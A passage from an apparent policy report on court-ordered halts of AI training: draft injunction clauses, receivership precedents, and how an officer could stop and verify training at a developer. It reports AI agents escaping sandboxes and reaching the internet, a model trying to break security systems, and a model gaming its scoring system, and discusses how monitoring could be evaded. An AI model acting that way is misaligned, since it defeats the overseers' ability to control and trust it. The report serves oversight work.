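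Adding a director is much less intrusive, and *Kleinberg* is a precedent for it. But one director could not outvote a united board, so the judge would also have to give the director a veto over training, which no known Delaware order has granted. The director would need the judgment to assess proposals and an engineer to explain them.

A veto's main weakness is that it works only on decisions that reach the board. Directors may approve a yearly compute budget without seeing individual runs, and a run that has already started needs no further vote. The order would have to require board approval for every covered run, including those already under way. Even then, the new director would learn of a violation only if someone reported it.

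An officer with sole authority over compute would have a single task, like the receiver in *Jagodzinski*, and leave everything else to the directors. Stuhlmiller gives another narrow example, *Krafft-Murphy*, in which people with asbestos claims needed a receiver to reach a dissolved company's insurance policies. More recently, a magistrate appointed a limited-purpose receiver under section 322 to pay sums that a company called EpicentRx owed after "serial noncompliance", according to the Delaware Court of Chancery (2026). EpicentRx challenged the ruling.

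Controlling compute is a bigger job than paying a debt, because customers' requests and much of the company's research may run on the same machines. The officer would decide every day which jobs could run, so they should have experience managing large computing clusters. Controlling those machines would likely leave gaps, since the directors could still rent capacity through an affiliate, license the weights to another company or fund a new venture with the same researchers. The order could narrow these gaps by requiring the officer's consent to new compute contracts and to any transfer of weights.

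Giving the officer sole authority over compute is the best of the three options for enforcing a halt. The officer directly controls what has to stop, and the petitioner can defend the order as the narrowest one that would work.

For a single shutdown, the judge might not need a custodian or receiver. If a party misses a deadline for a specific act, Rule 70 of the Court of Chancery's amended rules, which took effect on June 1, 2026, lets the judge appoint someone else to do it at that party's expense. The rule is not limited to corporations, so it could apply to a limited liability company that runs the data centers. But a person appointed only to cancel one run could not stop later runs.

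### Whose interests the officer must serve

Herrmann required a custodian who was "strictly impartial" and had business experience. That standard doesn't mention people outside the company, and neither does the one in *Bentas*, which concerns the company and its stockholders. The Delaware Supreme Court did count protecting employees as one advantage of selling TransPerfect, but those employees depended on the company.

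Suppose three months into a halt, the finance chief shows the officer a credible forecast that one more training run would double revenue. Outside evaluators estimate a 1% chance that the run would cause a serious accident, which would mostly harm strangers. The company can lose no more than its assets, however much harm it causes. An officer who considers only the company and its stockholders might well approve the run.

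The order therefore has to state that maintaining the halt takes priority over revenue, and that refusing to run profitable training is not a breach of duty. This instruction is easiest to justify under section 322, where the officer is appointed to carry out an order that the company disobeyed. A custodian is appointed to deal with a deadlock or a failed election, and the company would object that public safety has nothing to do with either.

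If the developer is a public benefit corporation, a custodian who exercises the directors' powers presumably inherits their duty to balance competing interests. That duty helps the petitioner, but the custodian could still strike the balance in favor of training.

### Who could serve

Stuhlmiller noted in March 2022 that Court of Chancery Rules 148 through 168 require a receiver to live in Delaware, although the court can waive or change the requirement. The requirement probably still stands. The Delaware Courts' *Rules of the Delaware State Courts* gives the Chancery rules as current to June 1, 2026, and it lists no amendment since July 2024 that names Rules 148 through 168. Few people with experience running AI data centers are likely to live in Delaware, so a petitioner should ask for a waiver or propose a local lawyer with a technical deputy.

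The court also wants to know who the candidates are. It complained in *In re VBR Agency* (2022) that some custodians and receivers had obtained appointments on "scant records" and then acted in ways that made judges question their selection, according to Morris James' *Chancery Requires Fuller Disclosure for Receiver Appointment*. A candidate to enforce a halt should disclose any stake in a rival developer, relevant past jobs and public statements about AI risk. Someone from a competitor might understand the systems best, but the company could reasonably object to showing that person its trade secrets.

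Once appointed, a receiver must file an itemized inventory of the company's assets and their probable value. If the receiver later acquires more of the company's property, *Rule 151. Duties after appointment* requires a supplementary inventory and, unless the new property is only money, an appraisal. These filings would give the judge a list of chips and saved models. They would also help anyone who wanted to steal the model weights, so the order should let the receiver file the sensitive parts under seal.

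### Clauses for a halt

An appointment order that forbids training is also an injunction. Rule 65 requires an injunction to state its terms specifically and describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. It cannot rely on another document for that description unless the document is attached, so an order against "training as the company's safety policy defines it" would need the policy attached.

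The draft below is for an officer with sole authority over compute. Its time limits are placeholders, and technical experts would have to fill in the schedules.

| Subject | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Companies covered | The halt binds the company and the affiliates in Schedule A. The company must use its ownership rights to make every other affiliate comply. |
| Covered computation | No one may create or change a model's weights with more computation than Schedule B allows. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning count. Related runs count together, whatever their names. |
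| Permitted work | The company may serve customers with the models in Schedule C and do research that neither changes weights nor tests other models. Testing any other model requires the officer's written consent. The officer may approve a change to the weights that repairs a dangerous fault. |
| Access and passwords | Within 24 hours, the company must give the officer administrator accounts, passwords, security keys and entry to every site. No one may revoke this access or delete a log without the officer's consent. |
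| New compute and copies | No one may obtain more compute, or copy or send weights outside the company, without the officer's consent. |
| Technical advisers | The officer may hire advisers who have no financial interest in the company or its competitors. Employees must answer their questions and follow the officer's instructions about compute. |
| Reporting dates | The officer must file an inventory of compute and saved models within 14 days, a report every 30 days, and a notice within one day of finding a violation. |
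| Priority and doubts | The officer must put the halt before revenue. If it is unclear whether a job is allowed, the job stays off until the judge decides. |
| Pay | The company must keep three months' estimated costs in a separate account. The officer submits itemized bills each month, and the judge settles disputes. |
| Immunity | The officer and advisers have judicial immunity for acts within this order. The company pays for their defense, and no one may sue them without this court's permission. |
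| End of the halt | The halt lasts 12 months. It ends sooner if the judge finds, with advice from an independent evaluator, that the company has met the conditions in Schedule D. If it has not met them by then, the judge may extend the halt after a hearing. |

A low limit in Schedule B would stop the routine fine-tuning that some customers pay for, while a high one would let the company strengthen its models through many small changes. A drafter could set a low limit and let the officer approve exceptions, but that would give the officer more work and the company more to argue about.

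Under Rule 65, an injunction binds the parties, their officers, employees, agents and lawyers, and anyone who actively helps them, but only if they have actual notice of it. A cloud provider that knowingly helped a developer evade the halt could fall into the last group, so the petitioner should send every provider a copy of the injunction on the first day.

The order needs its own arrangement for paying the custodian or receiver because the statutory one suits a liquidation. Under section 298, a receiver is paid from the company's assets before any distribution to creditors or stockholders, but a halt involves no such distribution. A separate account would also keep the custodian or receiver working during a billing dispute like the one at TransPerfect.

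An evaluator should be able to find each condition in Schedule D true or false. For example, an evaluator could check that "the company's monitors detected every staged escape attempt in three successive tests," but a condition that "the company's models are safe" would lead to a new lawsuit. The evaluator should design the tests, because the company might choose easy ones.

Even if the order sets a clear test for ending the halt, the company could ask the court to end it earlier. Rule 60 allows a judge to lift a final order when applying it in the future "is no longer equitable". The company might argue that the halt was hurting its stockholders without protecting anyone, because a rival had released a more capable model. The halt would remain in force while the judge considered the motion.

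An appeal would not automatically suspend the halt. Under Rule 62, the usual 30-day delay in enforcing a judgment does not apply to this kind of order, although the judge may grant a stay.

A petitioner who wants a preliminary injunction to stop training before trial must also post security under Rule 65 to cover the company's costs and damages if the injunction proves wrongful. If the developer had billions of dollars of idle chips, almost no stockholder could afford full security. The judge decides what amount is proper, so the petitioner would have to argue for a small one.

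### Restoring an insider's control

*Fortis v. Krafton* suggests a way to do without an outsider. In October 2021, Krafton, a South Korean games company, paid $500 million for Unknown Worlds, the studio behind *Subnautica*, and promised up to $250 million more, depending on later revenue. While that extra payment could still be earned, the contract left the studio's chief executive and two co-founders in control of its releases, budget and staff.

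By mid-2025, Krafton's main projection put the extra payment at about $192 million. Krafton locked the studio out of its publishing platform, dismissed all three executives and gave their board seats to its own representatives. On March 16, 2026, Will ruled that Krafton had broken the contract. Will's order put the chief executive back in charge with full operational authority, restored the studio's access to the platform and barred Krafton from using the studio's board to get around it.

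A developer could make a similar contract, promising a major investor that its head of safety would control all large training runs for five years and that the directors could dismiss that person only for serious misconduct. If the directors took that control away, the investor could ask the court to restore it without having to prove a deadlock or insolvency. The head of safety would already know the systems and the staff. The contract should include a specific performance clause, in which both sides agree that a court may order them to keep the promise instead of paying damages.

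However, the ruling came eight and a half months after the dismissals. To make up for the lost time, Will gave the studio 258 more days to earn the payment, but extra time would not undo a training run that the developer had already finished.

The studio's executives also had a financial reason to use the control they regained, since high sales would trigger the extra payment. By contrast, a head of safety who owned stock in the developer might lose money by keeping training off, and could resign. Before their dismissal, the executives had downloaded large amounts of company data to protect the studio's work from Krafton. Will called this wrongful but not dishonest, because they kept the data confidential and returned it. If a head of safety downloaded model weights, one carelessly handled copy could put them beyond any court's control, so the contract should forbid such downloads.

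Someone would also have to monitor the investor. Unless the contract gave another party the right to enforce it, the investor could release the developer from its promise, perhaps in exchange for cheaper stock.

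## What court-appointed managers have run or shut down

A court order can give an outsider authority over a company's data centers, but Delaware's cases offer little evidence that the outsider could run them. TransPerfect's founders kept managing the company under its custodian, and the receiver for ZST never gained control of the company's Chinese business. In federal cases, however, appointees have taken over a prison medical system and a city's water supply, closed businesses within days, and organized the sale of a major oil refiner.

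The judges in these cases were enforcing the Constitution, federal statutes or unpaid judgments, not Delaware corporation law, so a Delaware judge would not have to follow their rulings. The cases show what an outsider can accomplish with a court's support, but a handful of well-documented examples cannot show how often outsiders succeed.

### Medical care in California's prisons

Prisoners sued California in April 2001 over medical care so poor that it violated the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The state agreed in 2002 to introduce new medical policies prison by prison, and in 2004 to have outsiders assess its doctors. Even with extensions, it fell far short of the 2004 terms. In June 2005, after hearing six days of evidence, Judge Thelton Henderson decided to appoint a receiver.

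The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law Re Appointment of Receiver* (2005) describes the prison system whose health care the receiver would take over. The system held about 164,000 prisoners in 33 prisons and spent more than $1 billion a year on health care. Neither side disputed that a prisoner died needlessly every six to seven days. In the health division, 80% of senior management posts were vacant. The state's own consultant testified that the prison system used to hire any doctor with "a license, a pulse and a pair of shoes". Many medical staff thought of the prison warden as their real boss, despite the organization chart.

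Henderson's *Order Appointing Receiver* (2006) gave the receiver all the powers that the head of the prisons department had held over medical care, and barred the department head from using them. The receiver could hire and fire staff, buy equipment, renegotiate union contracts, read any record, interview employees in private and enter any prison unannounced. If a state law blocked the work and there was no adequate alternative, he could ask Henderson to waive it. Anyone who obstructed him risked being held in contempt of court.

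The state had to pay all the costs of the receivership, starting with $750,000 for the receiver's office within 30 days. Robert Sillen, a health administrator, took over on April 17, 2006, at a salary of $650,000, according to Prison Legal News (2006). But he still depended on state lawmakers for funding, and they cut the planned initial budget from $250 million to $100 million (Prison Legal News, 2006).

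Early on, Sillen got the department to pay more than $57 million in overdue bills to outside medical contractors, some of whom had waited four years. Medical staff also got raises, which California Correctional Health Care Services (2006) estimated would cost about $24 million in the first year if every post was full. The state had spent $90 million the year before on contract workers to cover its vacancies.

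Henderson replaced Sillen in January 2008 with J. Clark Kelso, a law professor. Kelso wanted $8 billion to upgrade medical and mental health facilities (LAist, *Court upholds federal oversight of California's prison medical care*). The state asked the court to end the receivership and the construction plan, even though it acknowledged that care had improved (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2009). In April 2010, a federal appeals court refused to end the receivership, concluding that it was the least intrusive way to fix the violations (California Correctional Health Care Services, *Receiver Responds to Appeals Court Affirmation*, 2010). It also ruled that it had no jurisdiction to review the construction plan.

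Kelso was still receiver in June 2026, 20 years after Sillen started. He reported in *Notice of Filing of Receiver's Sixty-Second Tri-Annual Report* (2026) that he had returned medical care at 31 prisons to state control, although three of them had since closed. Three more prisons remained under his authority. His office had cost $827,592 over the previous four months. All health care in the state's prisons costs about $4.2 billion a year, according to *Overview of 2026-27 Enacted Corrections Budget* by CURB, an advocacy group that wants lower prison spending. Kelso's office could stay small because the state's medical staff did most of the work.

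The results are mixed. In the same four months, state inspectors published final ratings for four prisons and found care adequate at two and inadequate at the other two, including a large medical facility that Kelso had handed back in March. Fifteen of 31 prisons had filled less than 75% of their permanent posts for doctors and other primary care providers, though 22 reached at least 90% once Kelso counted telemedicine and contract staff. His report has no figure comparable to the 2005 figure for needless deaths, so it doesn't show how many lives the receivership has saved.

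Critics mainly object to how long the receivership has lasted. Henderson set no end date. He said it would continue until the state had "the will, capacity, and leadership" to maintain adequate care, a standard on which a judge and the state can disagree for years.

The Los Angeles Times' *Judge Names Receiver to Fix Prison Health System* reported that Sillen did not control mental health care in the same prisons. A court handling a separate lawsuit over that care tried fines first. By 2025, the state had run up more than $95 million in fines over mental health staffing, according to Independent Voter News' *California Prison Health Care Is Still Failing*. Fines alone evidently did not produce the staff. A document from California's Assembly Budget Committee records that the court appointed a receiver too in September 2025.

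### Jackson's water system

The main water treatment plant in Jackson, Mississippi, failed in August 2022 and left about 150,000 people without reliable running water. The federal government sued the city under the Safe Drinking Water Act. On November 29, with the city's agreement, Judge Henry Wingate issued an order putting an "interim third-party manager" in charge of the water system. The manager was Ted Henifin, an engineer who had run a wastewater utility in Virginia.

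Henifin formed a corporation, JXN Water, to reorganize the system. According to the Mississippi Free Press, he faced broken meters and billing, worn-out plants and pipes, and too few qualified operators, technicians and field crews. Henifin later told Wingate that his small team had stepped into a "management and operational void". California's receiver, by contrast, had a large medical workforce to direct, even if parts of it were incompetent.

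Henifin started with much more money than most utility managers could expect. Mississippi Public Broadcasting reported a $600 million appropriation in that year's federal budget. An Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grant covered his professional budget (Henifin, 2023). Six months into the job, he had found at least 7,000 properties using water without an account. He expected billing them to help the system support itself without federal money.

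It is hard to measure how much Henifin has achieved because most of the detailed evidence comes from his own reports. He claimed significant progress in *Consolidated Report of Activities for the quarter ended June 30, 2025* (Henifin, 2025). The EPA checks these reports and responded to that one with comments and requests for clarification (EPA, *Comments on Consolidated Report of Activities*, 2026).

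But some of the old problems remained. *The Consolidated Report of Activities for the quarter ended December 31, 2025* (Henifin, 2026) has about 12 pages on precautionary boil-water notices and another five on delays. The summary of the next report, for the quarter ended March 31, 2026 (Henifin, 2026), has about three pages on financial challenges. Henifin had warned in autumn 2025, in the report for the quarter ended September 30, that all the planned work depended on having enough resources. By the end of April 2026, he had been interim manager for more than three years.

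The city's consent did not guarantee its support. Henifin and the mayor at the time, Chokwe Lumumba, had campaigned together for public trust in the water system, but the Mississippi Free Press reports that they later fell out publicly. City officials raised their complaints at Wingate's status conferences. An AI developer's board that agrees to a custodian could also turn against the custodian, especially if the custodian starts refusing its requests.

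### Closing a business on the first day

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can use section 13(b) of the FTC Act to ask a federal judge to stop a suspected fraud before trial. On March 6, 2017, it sued World Patent Marketing, a Florida company, alleging that the company charged inventors for patent and marketing help it did not deliver. The next day, the court appointed Jonathan Perlman, a lawyer, as temporary receiver.

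Four weeks later, Perlman told the judge that customers had sent more than 800 emails, most of them replies to his own messages (*The Receiver's First Interim Report*, 2017). His preliminary opinion was that the business should stay closed because it could not make a profit while obeying the law. FTC receivers commonly test whether a business can operate both lawfully and profitably, which would not justify closing an AI developer that earned a lawful profit from its existing models.

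The FTC often asks a court for a takeover order without telling the company, so that no one has time to move money or destroy records. In 2016 a judge issued such an order against Laptop & Desktop Repair, which bought used electronics. Hays (2016) filed the 36-page *Receiver's First Report* nine days later.

In a telemarketing case, a U.S. District Court found good cause to do five things at once:

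1. Freeze the company's assets, so that its owners could not withdraw or transfer them.
2. Give immediate access to the business premises.
3. Appoint a temporary receiver to take control.
4. Suspend the company's websites.
5. Disconnect its telephone services.

The court acted so quickly because the defendants might otherwise sell or hide assets and records. The order also did not rely entirely on their cooperation, because a web host can take down a site and a phone company can cut off a line without it.

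Court-appointed managers usually enter a company's building with a team. At Financial Education Services, which the FTC accused of running a credit repair scam, the receiver and his staff spent May 25 and 26, 2022, on site with FTC representatives. They took control of buildings, electronic assets and two vehicles, according to the receiver's report as quoted by BehindMLM (2022), a website that covers multilevel marketing.

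Companies now keep many of their records on other people's computers, so the order in *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Next-Gen, Inc. et al*, a case about mailed prize offers, defined documents to include files on remote servers and cloud systems. Its definition of an "electronic data host" covered anyone who stored data or hosted a server, including cloud storage providers. An order to stop AI training would need a similar definition for providers of computing power.

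Switching off servers can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. In an FTC case against a web hosting company, one customer told the court that the disconnection had shut down his legitimate businesses and was costing thousands of dollars a day. He wanted access to the servers to recover his content. If an AI developer used the same chips for training and for paying customers, cutting the power would create this problem on a much larger scale.

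The FTC has advantages that a stockholder in Delaware would lack. It can investigate before it sues, its staff can accompany the receiver, and federal rules excuse it from posting security for an injunction. Many of its targets may also have no lawful business worth preserving. A judge would probably be more reluctant to send a receiver unannounced into a company with millions of lawful customers.

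### The sale of Citgo's parent

Citgo is the seventh-largest oil refiner in the United States, according to The Maritime Executive's *Court Paves Way for Sale of Venezuelan-Owned Refiner Citgo* (2025). It operates refineries, pipelines, terminals and a fuel distribution network. Venezuela's state oil company owns it through PDV Holding, a Delaware company. In 2017 a mining company, Crystallex, went to federal court in Delaware to collect a debt from Venezuela, and the court eventually made PDV Holding's shares available to pay Crystallex and other creditors.

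Judge Leonard Stark appointed Robert Pincus as special master in 2021, the year his work as TransPerfect's custodian ended. Pincus had to design a sale of PDV Holding's shares and recommend a buyer. He did not run Citgo's refineries. Argus Media reports that Citgo had operated since 2019 under a board that the Venezuelan opposition appointed and the American government vetted.

The company's size is therefore weak evidence that an outsider can manage complex machinery. Pincus needed to understand bids, debts and sanctions. A mistake could have cost creditors billions of dollars, but it would not have caused a refinery fire. He could leave technical decisions to people who already knew how to make them and had no reason to stop refining oil while he worked.

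Even this narrow task took years. In November 2025, Stark approved a sale for about $5.9 billion to Amber Energy, an affiliate of the investment firm Elliott. His *CITGO Opinion* (2025) has sections on American sanctions, the need for Treasury approval, and three motions to disqualify people involved in the sale.

The main criticism concerned conflicts of interest. Gold Reserve, a losing bidder, said Pincus's advisers, Weil and the investment bank Evercore, had worked for Elliott or its affiliates on other matters. Energy Connects' *Elliott Affiliate's $6 Billion Citgo-Shares Bid Wins Auction* reports that Pincus and Amber denied any conflict or favoritism, and that Stark refused to disqualify Pincus or himself. Some creditors, who stood to recover almost nothing, also complained that Pincus had ignored the bidding rules when he chose Amber, according to BIC Magazine.

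Venezuela appealed, and in the latest known development, the appeals court postponed the hearing by two months in June 2026 (Simson, 2026, *Venezuela Wins Bid To Delay Hearing In Citgo Sale Case*). An officer enforcing a halt could face similar accusations if their advisers also worked for a rival developer.

### Stopping a business and running one

Perlman's job was much simpler than Kelso's or Henifin's. Once he controlled World Patent Marketing's premises and money, he could keep it closed even if every employee stayed home. Kelso and Henifin needed staff to keep working, because people get hurt if California's prison doctors or Jackson's water operators stay home. A receiver with lawyers, computer specialists and cooperative banks can close a company in a day or two, but rebuilding a workforce and repairing old equipment can take years.

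A halt at an AI developer would involve shutting down some operations and keeping others running, because the company would still have customers to serve. The Citgo case supports giving the officer control of only the compute and leaving the rest to the existing managers. But Pincus did not have to check whether Citgo's managers were secretly doing something the court had forbidden.

The cases had different resources and goals:

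| Case | Staff | Money | Target | Judge's involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California prisons | Existing state employees, whom the receiver could replace | The state pays all costs | Adequate medical care, with no numerical test | Regular reports for 20 years |
| Jackson water | Too few qualified workers | Large federal grants, but uncertain future income | Safe water from a system that can support itself | Quarterly reports and status conferences |
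| World Patent Marketing | Almost none needed once closed | Little needed once closed | Keep the business closed | A first report within a month |
| Citgo's parent | Managers and workers stayed | The refineries continued to earn revenue | Sell the shares | Approval of the advisers, the procedure and the buyer |

Court-appointed managers made the most progress when they could keep or replace the necessary staff, had enough money, knew what they had to achieve to finish, and could go back to an active judge. In Jackson, the manager had substantial money and an active judge but lacked trained workers and a reliable income. In California, the receiver controlled the staff and the state had to pay, but the vague target helped keep the receivership going for two decades.

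People on site can block a court-appointed outsider even when a judge supports them, as happened at ZST. Henderson's order addressed this problem by suspending the old boss's authority and letting the receiver fire anyone in the medical service. Firing people still helps only if someone else can do their work. California could hire temporary nurses at $67 an hour, but a court-appointed officer at an AI developer might struggle to find engineers outside the company who understood its training systems.

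A clear target is probably the easiest of these conditions for a halt to meet, because "no covered training on these chips" is closer to "sell these shares" than to "provide adequate medical care". But unlike a sale, which visibly closes, a halt requires someone to keep checking that the forbidden work has not restarted, and the judge would have to remain available for as long as the checking continued. In the California case, Henderson retired in 2017 and another judge took over the supervision.

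## Stopping an AI developer's training and keeping it stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own training in 2026, and their publications about it are the best guide to the practical work a custodian or receiver would have to do.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes two separate stops. OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from producing outputs in its research clusters (large groups of linked machines) if a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products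 were continuing in mid-August. OpenAI restarted a large run on August 28 under new security requirements, but its *Path to Astra* (2026) says some smaller experimental runs were still on hold four days later.

In September, OpenAI paused again after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time it halted both training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of these models resumed on October 1, after 11 days. OpenAI barred internet access for the restarted training.

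Anthropic started with narrower measures. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and scoring rules that models practice on) for about a month. After its own security incidents, it paused higher-risk environments for unreleased models for several weeks. Most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by August 31, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

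On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continued and that Anthropic said it would wait longer if its safeguards were not ready by January. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and suspended the general release of new ones.

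So managers can stop part of their training for days or weeks, if they want to, while the rest of the company keeps working. But at both companies the managers chose what to exempt and when to restart, and outsiders had little way to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that no one outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. The post still accepts that something in the schedule moved, because Anthropic's October stock market filing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

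The pauses also needed many people who knew the systems, whereas a custodian would arrive with a few advisers. Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work during the spring. By the end of November it had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from its training and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News.

A custodian would probably also face managers who disagreed with the halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development but calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". He is a chief executive who delayed his own model, so other chief executives would presumably resist a longer halt more strongly.

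### Taking control of the computers

A court-appointed officer would have to start with the administrators, the employees who can run jobs on any machine, change other people's permissions and delete records. The officer needs their names before arriving, because a hostile administrator could erase logs or begin copying model weights within minutes. But locking them all out would be a mistake, because they also keep customer services running. The officer could instead require two approvals for every sensitive command, one from a company engineer and one from the officer's own technical adviser.

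AI agents may have access too. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents test its defenses. They escaped their sandboxes (isolated computing environments), moved between systems and reached the live internet. In another OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol ran without its usual safeguards on the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation, and it tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56% of attempts. The newer Astra model never did. On the first day, an officer should therefore suspend any account that lets an agent start jobs or change permissions, and later restore these accounts one at a time.

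The next step is to block new jobs before canceling the forbidden ones. Large training systems often restart a job automatically after a machine fails, so a run that an engineer cancels too early may start again.

Before canceling a run, the engineer should save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model partway through training. This preserves the work the company has paid for and gives the judge evidence of what the company was training. But it also makes it easy to restart training. In February, Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model was learning to game its scoring system, so it discarded three days of reinforcement learning and continued from an earlier checkpoint. To prevent a restart, an officer could encrypt the checkpoints and keep a key that the company needs to open them.

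The inventory of chips will take longer. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. The company buys capacity from several providers, and each probably has its own control software and billing records. The officer must find out who owns or leases every machine, including affiliates' machines, and who can switch each one off.

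| When | Task | Whose help the officer needs | If they refuse or resign |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | Take control of administrator accounts and suspend agents' access | Administrators and security staff | Cloud providers and software suppliers may be able to restore access, but this could take days |
| First day | Block new jobs, save checkpoints and cancel covered runs | Engineers who run the job scheduler, and the lead engineer on each run | Providers can cut off rented machines, but unsaved work is lost and customers may lose service |
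| First week | List all owned, leased and rented compute | Finance, purchasing and data center staff | Outside accountants can compile most of the list from bills, leases and suppliers' records |
| First week | Find copies of the weights and restrict outgoing traffic | Storage and security engineers | An outside security firm can block traffic but may miss some copies |
| First month | Decide which paused jobs may restart | Researchers who understand the jobs | The jobs stay off, including useful safety research |
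| Throughout | Keep customer services and security running | Engineers on call day and night | The officer may have to reduce service, offer retention pay or hire contractors |

An employee who defies the order can be held in contempt, but an American court will generally not force anyone to stay in a job. If the five people who understand the job scheduler all resign, the judge cannot order them back, so the officer should offer them retention pay on the first day and ask each of them to train a substitute.

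If the staff will not help, the main fallback is to cut off the company's cloud account, which the provider can do without them. But this could also stop permitted work. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to a company filing quoted by Tom's Hardware, so the same account could contain a forbidden training run and a hospital's customer service.

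Protecting the weights would be easier at a company that had already improved its security. Anthropic has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold its weights, and has set its clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Mynavi News reports that it has also begun to require restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. A court-appointed officer there would have fewer people and machines to watch.

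### Why training and inference are hard to separate

A developer might use reinforcement learning to make a model better at writing software. The training system gives the model a programming task, the model writes many attempted solutions, and a grader scores them. The system then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring solutions more likely, sends the new weights to the machines that write the solutions, and starts again.

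Only the adjustment changes the model's weights. Writing the solutions is inference, which can take up much of the computation and looks, from outside, a lot like serving a customer who has asked the same model for code.

An evaluation is even harder to distinguish from training because it can involve the same tasks, attempts and scores without adjusting the model's weights. A developer could run large "evaluations" throughout a halt, save the results, and use them to adjust the weights on the day the halt ends. An order that forbids only changes to the weights would permit this.

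Research agents pose a similar problem because they write code, test ideas and analyze results on the same clusters. According to UNN, a November study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If a six-month halt let the agents keep working, the developer could come out of it with better training code and thousands of new practice tasks, and recover some of the lost time.

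OpenAI's decisions suggest that an order should cover some inference. In both of its pauses, the company restricted internal inference as well as training because it worried that agents might escape.

Anthropic has tried a narrower rule. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Security and safety research may continue. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work. This would matter even more under a court order, because a team that wanted to keep working would have a strong reason to describe its project as safety research. Some projects really do improve both safety and capability. For example, a method that stops a model from cheating on its tasks also makes the model more useful.

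### Three possible rules

The simplest rule is to switch everything off. An adviser could check compliance with a power meter, without having to understand any of the computing jobs. But a full shutdown would also cut off customers and stop the company's security monitoring, so it is hard to justify for more than a few hours.

Under a cap on total compute, the company could still train, because it would choose what to run. At most 27% of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware, so a cap of 30% might have left service to them intact. But the company could limit its free service or turn away less profitable customers, and use the freed chips for a training run.

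A developer with 100,000 accelerators (specialized AI chips), each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would have a combined rate of 4 × 10^19 and would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in ARI's blueprint, in 29 days. Under a 30% cap, it would need about 96 days if it stopped serving customers altogether. A cap therefore slows a very large training run but does not prevent it, and does even less to stop reinforcement learning on an existing model, which can need far less computation.

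The third rule is that only jobs on a list approved by the officer may run. OpenAI did something similar after the July attack, when it restored a limited way to run code and then decided job by job what else could resume. Anthropic required its staff to recertify every environment they had repaired during the April freeze before using it in another training run.

Of the three rules, only a list separates forbidden work from permitted work, but it needs many reviewers. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and every flagged one needed a human decision. Some reviewers wrongly dismissed the warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in use. An officer with three or four advisers would fall behind much sooner. The company would then complain, with some justification, that the officer was blocking work the order allowed.

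The best arrangement is probably to stop all research jobs on the first day, keep customer services running, and then gradually admit jobs from an approved list. The officer could approve whole categories, such as requests to a released model whose weights have not changed. A cap on research compute would limit the damage if someone got a forbidden job onto the list.

### What an officer could check

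An officer who does not trust the managers needs evidence from several sources, because each can be misleading.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Job logs | Who started a job, on which machines and with which model | Jobs with false descriptions, deleted entries and machines outside the logging system |
| Chip use | Whether chips are busy, and roughly what kind of calculation they are doing | Whether a busy chip is serving a customer or producing attempts for reinforcement learning |
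| Network traffic | Heavy exchanges among machines that are training together, and new weights on their way to other machines | Small runs on a few machines, and training methods that need little communication |
| Power draw | Whether a site is running, and how hard | What it is running, especially if customers are using the freed chips |
| Cloud bills | How much capacity the company has rented, according to someone outside it | What the company ran, and any capacity that a partner rented for it |

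Cloud bills may not show whether training has stopped. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion in total whether or not it uses the capacity. Under a contract like that, the monthly charge could be the same for an idle cluster as for one being used for training. The officer should ask the provider for usage records as well as invoices.

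Comparing these sources can reveal what no single one would show. A fleet of 100,000 accelerators has 2.4 million chip-hours available a day. An adviser can add up the hours in the job logs, compare the total with the providers' records and the power readings, and ask the company to explain any difference. If 1% of the hours remain unexplained, that equals 1,000 accelerators working full time, which could perform about 10^24 operations in 30 days on the assumptions above. That is a hundredth of ARI's threshold, but it could be enough to improve an existing model.

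The adviser must also check whether the logs are accurate. One way is to rerun a random sample of logged jobs on separate machines, using the approved weights and the same inputs, and compare the outputs. If 1% of the jobs are disguised training and the test always detects them, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the test detects only half of the disguised jobs, the chance falls to 78%. The output of a legitimate job may vary slightly between chips, so the adviser has to allow for small differences, and a dishonest engineer could try to hide training within that margin. Rerunning customers' requests would also expose their data.

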